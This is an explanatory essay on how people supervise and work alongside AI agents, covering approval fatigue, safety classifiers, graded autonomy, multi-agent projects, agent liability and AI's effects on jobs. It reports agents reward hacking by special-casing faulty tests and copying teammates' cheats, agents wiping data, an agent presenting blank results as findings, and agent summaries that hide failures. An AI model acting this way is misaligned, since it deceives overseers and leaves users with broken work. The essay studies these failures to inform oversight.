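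Working with a strong AI tool may make reviewers worse. *When the Scaffold Stays On* describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool paid less attention, deferred to it and stopped improving. People who rarely find a mistake have little reason to keep looking, and the mistakes left in a strong model's work tend to be hard to see.

The pattern in the meta-analyses therefore suggests that people will add less to individual decisions as AI overtakes them at more tasks. But even if people hand over all the checking, they might still be better than AI at choosing the question. Most of these experiments didn't test this, because they gave everyone the same question. Agents' failures on research tasks when working alone suggest that this kind of judgment was still valuable in late 2026.

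Better AI models may also make skill loss harder to notice. In the worked case above, raising α from 1 to 2 would lead the patient worker to use AI for much more of the job (u = 0.625). Long-run output would rise to 1.23, while skill would fall to 0.375. The change would be a clear success by the company's measures. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a more capable AI can lengthen the period when delegation seems beneficial and eventually leave more learners with low skill.

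Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts get so much out of AI because they developed their judgment without it, and that companies are cutting back the junior work through which the next generation would have developed theirs. This could leave fewer people able to direct AI later, which would matter less if models could direct themselves well by the time today's experts retire.

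The 19% slowdown was measured with models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about developers who use Fable 5.2. Two other findings depend less on the model: developers misjudged their own speed, and people struggle to know when to trust a machine that is better than they are. The second appeared with simple classifiers before 2023 and again with generative AI in 2026. But even the newer review covers only peer-reviewed papers, so few of its experiments can have used the agents that people now leave to work for hours.

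## How people supervise agents in practice

Few of those experiments covered agents that people leave to work alone. Shneiderman's claim about control applies to these agents, since he expected strong human control to make highly automated systems more reliable and more popular. Agents now come with logs, previews, approval prompts and ways to undo mistakes. Field studies and companies' records show how people use these features.

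### Three ways to run a coding agent

The developer at the online shop could supervise the agent's repair of the discount rule by approving every edit and command, by approving a plan at the start and reviewing the finished change, or by letting the agent run unattended and looking only if something breaks.

On Shneiderman's graph, which has automation on one axis and human control on the other, approving every edit looks like high control with moderate automation, since the agent writes the code but can't proceed without the developer. Approving a plan and reviewing the result looks close to the corner Shneiderman recommends, where both are high, since the agent does all the work between the developer's two decisions. An unattended run has the most automation and the least control.

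These positions assume that people can use the controls well. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent asks before taking consequential actions and the user can interrupt at any time. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) object that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. In their view, people can step in usefully only if they know what the system can do, see what it is doing and can direct it. They found that builders mostly supplied ways to step in, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

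A fair test of the control claim therefore has to measure whether people catch problems. Counting the buttons they could press isn't enough.

### Prompts that people approve without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether users would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

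The testers blocked 13.6% of the 1,053 commands, while the classifier in auto mode blocked 89%. The classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved and missed only 6 that they had blocked. If both had checked every command, they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the classifier blocked alone.

People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this pattern approval fatigue. Shneiderman had said that researchers still needed objective measures of control, and the share of dangerous commands people block is one. By that measure, approving every step belongs much lower on the control axis than the design suggests.

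The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and had little to lose. A developer protecting a real customer database would probably pay more attention. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to show that fewer interruptions are safe. Its evidence from real use is weaker than the experiment. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

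By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. This counts against Shneiderman's claim if the results were no worse. They may even have improved where a classifier took over the checking.

The evidence against other forms of control is weaker, because people take plans much more seriously than command prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan usually comes before the work starts and describes the job in terms the developer cares about, whereas the fiftieth command prompt is about a detail in the middle of it. A user who rejects a plan may only want a small change, but must at least have formed an opinion about the plan.

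A person who approves an agent's plan can still be surprised by what the agent does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. At the shop, a plan to "correct the discount rule" could look fine, but the agent could then edit the rule in only two of the three files that contained it.

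### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes as people get used to an agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code approved all its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Manual approval was the default at the time, so people who used automatic approval had chosen to turn it on.

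Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have gained automation without giving up all control, much as Shneiderman hoped.

Some of the additional interruptions may simply replace refusals. In manual mode, a developer who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt, but in automatic mode the developer has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Not all interruptions were corrections. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent in about 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases, they had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

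The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, which makes the agent easy to monitor, so these figures are weak evidence about runs that last for hours. Among businesses that use Claude through its API, 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with only 67% on complex ones.

Claude partly made up for this by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks in Claude Code, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Stopping to ask helps only when a model recognizes that it is unsure, which GPT-6 Astra evidently did not do when it reported its own blank answers as a research finding.

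Developers who don't watch an agent work can still review the finished code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents over seven months in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient about all code.

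Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were probably getting used to the agents and looking less closely. They point out that a reviewer's own experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the agents improved. But they had no measure of code quality, and reviewers would also write fewer comments if there were fewer faults. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean more careful reading but more likely means a longer queue.

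Even in the latest tenth, fewer than half of the reviews ended in approval, though most of the rest were comments rather than formal requests for changes. That is still far below the 97% approval rate for command prompts. Reviewing a whole change seems to leave more room for judgment than approving its parts one at a time.

### Right answers from wrong methods

Some failures are hard to spot even with a full record of the agent's work. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group.

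The agent measured only one fly, which happened to be typical, so its answer fell within the accepted range and it initially passed. If three flies speed up by 2, 5 and 8 millimeters per second when the light comes on, the average is 5, and measuring only the middle fly also gives 5. If they speed up by 2, 3 and 10, the average is still 5, but the middle fly gives 3. The lead researcher called the agent's result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team found the problem only when it examined how the agent had reached its answer.

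Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a fairly simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages would take about half an hour at 240 words a minute. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that agents' summaries of their own work are not a safe substitute, because they can hide failures or misstate why the agent acted.

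The lead researcher preferred small checks that a biologist can read at a glance. Passi and Singh also recommend this kind of selective information over exhaustive logs. In another task, agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. A walking fly alternates its left and right front legs, so a graph in which they move together reveals a mistake early. The check can miss some errors, though. One programming language numbers video frames from 0 and another from 1, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame while the graph still looks right.

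More detailed instructions might prevent some of these mistakes, but they take work to write. The team argued about how much of the method to include in its prompts, because a short prompt left the agent to guess and a long one could give away the solution. In a small experiment, the agent did a little worse with the short prompt, but the long one made the run more expensive.

These cases come from one laboratory whose staff were testing agents rather than relying on them, so they don't show how often such errors happen. They do show that undoing an agent's work helps only after somebody has noticed a mistake. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But even if a biologist could reverse almost everything an agent did, they could still publish the result from one fly if they didn't notice the error.

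### People who like agents they can't steer

Ordinary users had trouble with more basic controls. Shome and colleagues asked 31 people who had never used an agent to try OpenAI's Operator and a rival, Manus. Participants planned a holiday, made slides or worked out how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Fourteen ran into at least one operational error. When Operator got stuck, it generally froze without an error message, and many users didn't realize that anything had failed.

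Manus, by contrast, showed a detailed log, but the entries went by faster than people could read them. One participant complained of "non-stop spewing". Some people ignored the log and waited for the result. Others wanted to follow the work but couldn't pick out the important steps among entries such as "clicking element".

Several participants wanted better ways to steer the agent while it worked, including a pause button and a stop button. Both products already had a button for taking over the agent's computer, but it confused people. When Operator prompted one participant to take over and log in to a website, she thought it was handing the whole job back to her.

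The participants nevertheless rated the agents highly. Average usability scores ranged from about 69 to 91 out of 100 across tasks, and most counted as "good" or "excellent". The tasks were simple, and the agents' novelty may also have raised the scores. Nobody tried a version with better controls, so the study can't show whether people would prefer one. It does show that people can enjoy using an agent they can't supervise, so an agent's popularity is poor evidence that its users can control it.

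### Whether to strengthen human control or replace some of it

Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They ranked systems by how much the model controls, from a program that only displays the model's answer to one that lets the model write and run new code. They concluded that risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people give up control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit. Agents have since wiped data and taken other harmful actions, which has given the warning more weight.

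The benefit is harder to dismiss now that agents finish long programming tasks alone. The ranking also assumes that more autonomy means less human control, an assumption Shneiderman disliked in the older scale of automation. The preferred alternative, semi-autonomous systems that keep people partly in charge, depends on people being able to exercise that control.

A false alarm in 1980 shows what people can contribute. US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. A developer asked to approve one more command usually lacks that kind of independent information.

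Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are much less confident in human supervision. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", building on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Anthropic's experiment supports their claim about attention, which faded within a single session. Their claim that supervision also erodes skill depends on the more mixed evidence about people who delegate their work.

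Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn that training could make the problem worse. If developers reward agents for work that users approve, and tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, agents may learn to write smoother reports instead of doing better work. They present this as a possible feedback loop and do not show that it has happened in a particular product.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's remedies include asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related changes into one review and moving people between tasks. Companies could also plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. This would give managers a running measure of control, much like Anthropic's experiment, but the three acknowledge that it is also a form of workplace surveillance.

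Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the way people learned when to trust search engines is a poor guide to whether they will learn to supervise agents, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions. They also cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI. This is a harder problem for their proposals, because people may not want to use them. If users do dislike such systems, the two halves of Shneiderman's claim conflict, because the design that makes supervision more reliable would be less popular.

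Shneiderman still thinks better interfaces can give people both. In his March 2026 *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, he proposed adding control panels to chatbots, with buttons, menus and sliders that show people what they can ask for and let them easily reverse their choices. He thinks most users don't know, for example, that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles. He also objects to the word "agent", because only people have intentions and a computer is "just a tool (or a supertool)".

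Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information, replied that "just a tool" may understate the practical stakes. A hammer doesn't change what its users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn or obscure who is accountable. Shah thought "supertool" captured the difference well. He also suggested a competition to build a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than a blank prompt box.

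Control panels might have helped the participants who struggled to put their preferences into words, since recognizing an option is easier than thinking of one. But Shneiderman's examples are mostly booking and shopping sites, where a person makes a few choices and quickly sees the result. They show how to direct a system at the start, but not how to judge three hours of its work. He also reports no experiment comparing the panels with ordinary chat.

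Anthropic argues for graded autonomy, in which the amount of supervision depends on the action. It says people don't need to approve everything if they can intervene when it matters. In auto mode, a classifier is meant to block only actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its staff seem to trust auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes them as saying that almost everyone at the company uses it.

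Anthropic and its critics both want to save people's attention for decisions that need it, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also recommend automatic checks where no judgment is necessary. They disagree mainly about how much a machine can check. A classifier can recognize a command that deletes a database, but the agent that measured one fly did nothing dangerous for a classifier to block.

### Graded autonomy in Utah's prescribing pilot

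How much autonomy an AI system gets can depend on the stakes or on its record. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes letting AI handle low-risk work, such as data entry, on its own, but leaving the final decision to people in high-risk work, such as robotic surgery. Utah instead reduces supervision in stages as an AI system treats more patients.

In early 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterward. These stages resemble approving an agent's every edit and then reviewing its finished work.

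Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) instead describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would mean many more checks. The system can also refuse a renewal and refer the patient to a doctor, as it did when the reporter tried it.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of those recommendations. Some of the disagreements may be matters of opinion, but those renewals would go through if nobody checked beforehand. The sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the recommendations, though the state has started an independent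 review.

Reviews of 250 or even 1,250 patients can also miss the AI's rare mistakes, even if physicians check every case perfectly, because those mistakes may not occur in the cases reviewed. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 100, the chance of no such mistake among the first 250 patients would be 8%. If the rate were one in 1,000, the chance would be 78% for the first 250 and 29% for all 1,250.

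For those failures, the limit on what the AI may prescribe could matter more than the reviews. The AI can only renew existing prescriptions, so a mistake that every physician missed would probably do less harm than if the AI could start new treatments.

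## Systems of many agents and the infrastructure they need

Utah's prescribing AI works inside a system of doctors, pharmacies and patient records that existed long before it. Jordan had such systems in mind in 2018 when he argued that human-imitative AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for useful augmentation or infrastructure. Both parts of that claim can now be tested against experience since then.

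### Whether imitation was the route to useful assistants

The language models behind the most widely used assistants are first trained to imitate human writing by predicting the next word in it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call the models' ability to solve math problems or write limericks a "strange emergent property" of that training.

Few people doubted Jordan's strict claim, but the more practical version, that imitation is a poor route to useful assistance, has held up poorly. A single general-purpose model now helps with code, letters and spreadsheets, tasks for which engineers might otherwise have built separate tools.

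Jordan (2025), in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, calls a language model a "collectivist" artifact. Its user deals indirectly with the vast number of people whose writing went into it, so he thinks comparing the model to a culture is as reasonable as comparing it to a person. This describes the data well, but it doesn't show that the forecast was right, because a laboratory trying to copy human language would have collected the same writing.

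Prediction alone didn't produce a good assistant. OpenAI had offered GPT-3, which also predicted text, since 2020, but it attracted a far smaller audience than ChatGPT. Developers then trained models on people's ratings of the models' answers, put the models in a chat window and connected them to search and other tools. Coding agents later gained much of their skill from training that used automatic tests to reward working code, whether or not a person would have written it that way.

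The credit is hard to divide, since few people would use an assistant that lacked any one of these parts. But imitation produced a model that could write fluently about almost anything, and the other parts then improved that model. Jordan seems to have underestimated how much imitation could achieve.

### Teams of agents with one goal

Mathematics offers favorable conditions for testing whether capable agents are enough to make a system of many agents reliable, because the agents share one goal and a computer can check the result.

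In August 2026, a small team at Anthropic set dozens of Claude agents to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but nobody had translated it into a form that a computer could check in full. Several early attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some success, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

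The effort succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform designed by the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University. Peng's laboratory at Columbia describes the platform as a shared tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs (DAPLab, 2026). If theorem C depends on A and B, one agent can prove A while another proves B, and a later agent can find both and use them to prove C. Each statement also has a plain-language description, which helps agents search for results to reuse.

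With the platform, the agents finished in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. People occasionally commented on priorities, such as asking for one theorem "to be done soon", but Anthropic says they wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof, so mathematicians had done much of the planning decades earlier.

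The run produced about six billion output tokens, which would cost about $240,000 at the newer model's price of $40 per million (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

This supports Jordan's view that capable agents are not enough on their own, since the agents failed until people gave them a better way to share their work. However, Anthropic reports no controlled comparison of the two setups, and the need for special infrastructure may shrink as models improve. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November, a team of 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2 had reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database. Anthropic says the new model formalized the proof in 30 hours. Those agents still needed a shared record, and their engineers already knew the job was possible.

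People had a larger part in formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, who gave the agents a blueprint drawn from published books and papers. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work also exposed 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that had to be resolved, so the checking improved on the published proof.

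Teams of agents have also built ordinary software. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked in parallel without active human intervention and produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, a demanding test.

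In all these projects, people set a single goal for all the agents, and the work could be checked without relying on the agents' own opinion. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, with defined requests and results, but struggle when they must deal with each other as lasting peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Companies and markets are full of such peer relationships, so the mathematical projects are weak evidence of how well agents would work there.

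### How cheating spreads among agents

Even agents with the same goal can lead one another astray. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and analysis in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions prohibited treating test inputs specially and required them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

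At the online shop, a faulty test might require a discount for a member who spends exactly $20. An honest agent would report the test, while a cheating agent would add a line that gives the discount on that one order without changing the rest of the rule.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed their teammates' code and labeled it "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

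The 94% comes from teams in which the first cheats arose on their own, perhaps on problems where cheating was easy. Another experiment avoided this weakness by controlling how many accepted cheats each agent saw. Seeing one accepted cheat instead of none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most. The rate rose from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra.

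The instructions were part of the problem. When they said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases, even with no teammate's work to copy. Without that sentence, they cheated in only 4 of 68. The 7% figure for agents working alone therefore understates how readily this model cheats when it learns how the grading works.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the reviewed code cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat provides both permission and a method, so a reviewer who rejects the code but leaves it in the file removes only the permission.

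Warnings worked better when they came early. When the file showed a cheat without a label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors. After one planted agent began to cheat, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, though, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

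How agents respond to a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may not hold elsewhere. About 80% of the agents in Vaid's experiments ran on a single model, and all the tasks were programming problems. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating starts in ordinary use.

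Some evidence comes from outside these experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes undesired behavior that seems to have spread through a real group of agents, though it is unclear how strongly. In a case study by Paglieri and colleagues that Vaid discusses, agents reported a cheat to their group but had no tools to stop it.

Sharing work lets agents learn quickly from one another, but they can pick up harmful behavior just as quickly, as Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*. The Fermat agents also built on one another's work, but Lean would reject a false proof no matter how many agents had copied it. Vaid recommends a similar check for ordinary software, where a system would label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

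### What agents need when they deal with strangers

The agents in these teams had one owner, who could replace the platform or shut the project down. Suppose instead that the online shop's agent orders 500 mugs at $4 each from an agent that works for a supplier. The two businesses need several things around their agents:

- Identity. The supplier has to know which business the agent represents.
- Permissions. The shop needs to set a limit, such as $3,000 per order, and the supplier needs a way to check it.
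- Provenance. The shop needs to know where the supplier's reviews and safety certificates came from, and whether anyone has altered them.
- Payments. The bank needs proof that the shop authorized the purchase.
- Liability. Somebody has to bear the cost if 5,000 mugs arrive.
- Protocols. The agents need common formats for calling tools and for exchanging offers.

By the end of 2025, companies had published designs for several parts of this infrastructure. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives agents a standard way to find and use tools, and Google's Agent2Agent lets agents describe their abilities and send each other tasks. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a digital mandate that states what the agent may buy. The C2PA standard, from a group of technology and media companies, attaches a signed history to images and other files. The consumer agents of 2026 partly avoid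 the identity problem by acting through their users' existing accounts.

A payment mandate can prove that the shop authorized an order, and a signed file can prove who issued a certificate, but neither shows that the certificate is true or establishes who pays for a mistake. Hadfield and Koh, who study law and economics, wrote in September 2025 that systems for identifying and registering agents were still missing. They point out that identity for people is a legal invention too. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames partly to collect taxes, and companies must register before they can sue or be sued.

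One of two ways Hadfield and Koh consider to assign liability is to register every agent to a person or company that answers for whatever it does. But courts seldom hold people responsible for harm they couldn't foresee or prevent, and the law of agency usually limits an owner's liability to acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. Suppose an agent with a $3,000 spending limit orders $20,000 worth of mugs. The supplier should have refused the order if it could see the limit, but it has a better claim if the limit was hidden. So permissions that only one side can read leave much of the liability problem unsolved.

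The other way is to make the agent a legal person that others can sue, like a corporation. It would need assets of its own for a court to seize. If the shop gave its agent only $5,000, a supplier that lost $18,000 could recover at most $5,000 from it, so the law would probably have to require agents to hold a minimum sum or carry insurance.

Good records could also discourage bad behavior, because other agents could refuse to deal with one that had broken a contract. But Hadfield and Koh warn that a permanent blacklist might exclude an agent for one accident, and that buyers might crowd toward a few agents with long histories. Without secure records, though, an agent might erase or falsify its past. Hadfield and Koh also suggest licenses for agents in fields such as law and finance, much like those for human professionals.

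Licensing each agent separately would miss mistakes that many agents make at once. Suppose 1,000 shops use agents to order mugs from the same supplier, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of ordering ten times too many. About 10 shops will receive too many mugs. If all the agents run on the same model and the same odd price list triggers the mistake, there may be no bad orders for months and then 1,000 in a day. The average number of bad orders is the same, but the supplier can handle 10 returns much more easily than 1,000. Hadfield and Koh cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when US markets lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse.

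An agent can also represent its user badly while obeying every rule. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. The clones can search an infinite pool, but each is a slightly inaccurate copy of the person it represents. When enough traits matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves.

### Jordan's markets and contracts

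Hadfield and Koh mainly ask which institutions agents will need. Jordan wants engineers to design the incentives along with the software, and he uses mice to explain why a group can need different behavior from an individual. In his example, a maze has 60 pieces of food on the left and 30 on the right. A mouse on its own should always go left. If 90 mice all go left, they share 60 pieces and leave 30 uneaten. If each goes left two times out of three, about 60 go left and 30 go right, and there is roughly one piece for each mouse. Many copies of one agent could likewise all make the same choice and leave the alternatives unused, as could drivers who all follow the airport app down one road.

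Jordan's main working example is a three-sided market for recorded music that connects musicians, listeners and brands. Software recommends songs to listeners and to brands that need music for advertising. When a brand uses a song, the musician gets paid at once, and other brands can see how the audience responded. United Masters, which uses this design, has signed more than 1.5 million musicians, but that number doesn't show how many earn a living from it. Jordan advised on the design and sits on the company's board.

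Another design is for platforms that sell their users' data. Users may leave such a platform because they give up privacy and get nothing more in return. Jordan suggests that platforms promise to add a stated amount of random noise to the data before selling it. More noise attracts users but lowers the price buyers will pay, so the platform has to find a balance. To predict the balance, a designer has to model what users, platforms and buyers each want.

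His most detailed proposal deals with companies that know more than their regulator. Suppose a license to sell a self-driving car is worth $1 billion, and an unsafe car has a 5% chance of passing the safety test. If entering the test costs $10 million, a company with an unsafe car can expect to gain $40 million (5% of $1 billion, minus the fee). If entry costs $60 million, it can expect to lose $10 million. At that higher fee, a company that knows its car is safe and has an 80% chance of passing can still expect to gain $740 million. The higher fee therefore deters companies with unsafe cars, even if the regulator doesn't know which cars are unsafe.

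Jordan's version offers companies a menu of such contracts, and the regulator uses the test results to control how many unsafe cars get through. The same approach might work for licensing agents, but it depends on a reliable estimate of how often an unsafe system passes. That estimate would be hard to get for an agent that behaves differently once it can see other agents' work.

Jordan admits that the field is far from the engineering he has in mind. Chemical and electrical engineers use well-established equations to build large systems from parts that they can understand, test and repair separately. AI has no equivalent, and he writes, "We are winging it." This lack fits the evidence that capable agents are not sufficient, but it doesn't rule out their helping to build what is missing. A model that can settle old problems in mathematics might well find a better menu of contracts than an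 economist would, though a regulator would still need the legal power to enforce them.

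## Jobs, productivity and the concentration of power

The most direct test of Brynjolfsson's warning about bargaining power is a study he co-wrote, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It tracks monthly employment using records from ADP, a payroll provider. The title compares young workers to the canaries that miners took underground because gas affected the birds first. The first version appeared in August 2025, and the latest covers employment through June 2026.

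### Fewer first jobs in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021, leaving between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at any one time. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models and divided the ranking into fifths, with software development in the most exposed fifth.

They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

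Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Since 2022, their employment has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, while departures fell in both groups. This differs from the displacement that Acemoglu and Restrepo described, in which workers lose tasks they already do. The people affected were never hired, so a study of existing staff would miss them.

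The gap is also too small to stand out in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the exposed occupations in 2022. A 19% shortfall among young workers in those occupations therefore equals at most about 1% of all jobs.

Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed occupations, though the records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares. With pay unchanged and 19% fewer jobs, the group's total earnings are about 19% lower than they would have been, which matters for the distribution claim even if nobody's salary fell.

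### Where AI automates and where it complements

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's labels for conversations with Claude to separate automation from augmentation. They compared occupations by the total amount of related use and by the shares that counted as automation and as augmentation.

Among the youngest workers, only automation was associated with falling employment. Their employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation (roughly the typical distance from the average). This difference shrank steadily with age. Among workers aged 41 to 49, more augmentation was associated with employment growth about 2 percentage points higher.

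This is what the critics would have expected, but the labels are weak evidence for it. They describe what Claude's users asked for, and those users may not work at the firms in the payroll data. The main analysis also uses labels from early 2025 to explain changes that began in 2022. A company might have stopped hiring juniors for some other reason, and its remaining staff might then have given the juniors' work to Claude. The result for young workers did remain similar with later releases of the labels.

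Brynjolfsson and colleagues now call the second kind of use "complementary" instead of "augmentation". In growth theory, labor-augmenting technology multiplies what a worker can do, which doesn't always make employers want more workers. The change fits the economists' more recent doubts about the older pair of terms.

Others have looked for the same pattern in national data and not found it. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale reported that measures of exposure, automation and augmentation had no clear relationship with changes in employment or unemployment, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. But the Budget Lab looked for disruption across the whole labor market, where a gap of at most 1% of jobs would be hard to see.

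### Interest rates, remote work and education

Two economists at Google, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), attribute the decline in exposed occupations to interest rates. In *Looking for the Ladder*, they examined 238 million US job postings and found that openings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising rates that March, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the decline in software and customer service, the payroll study's two main examples, had happened by June 2023. Few companies could have reorganized their work around a chatbot by then, and nobody was selling a dependable agent.

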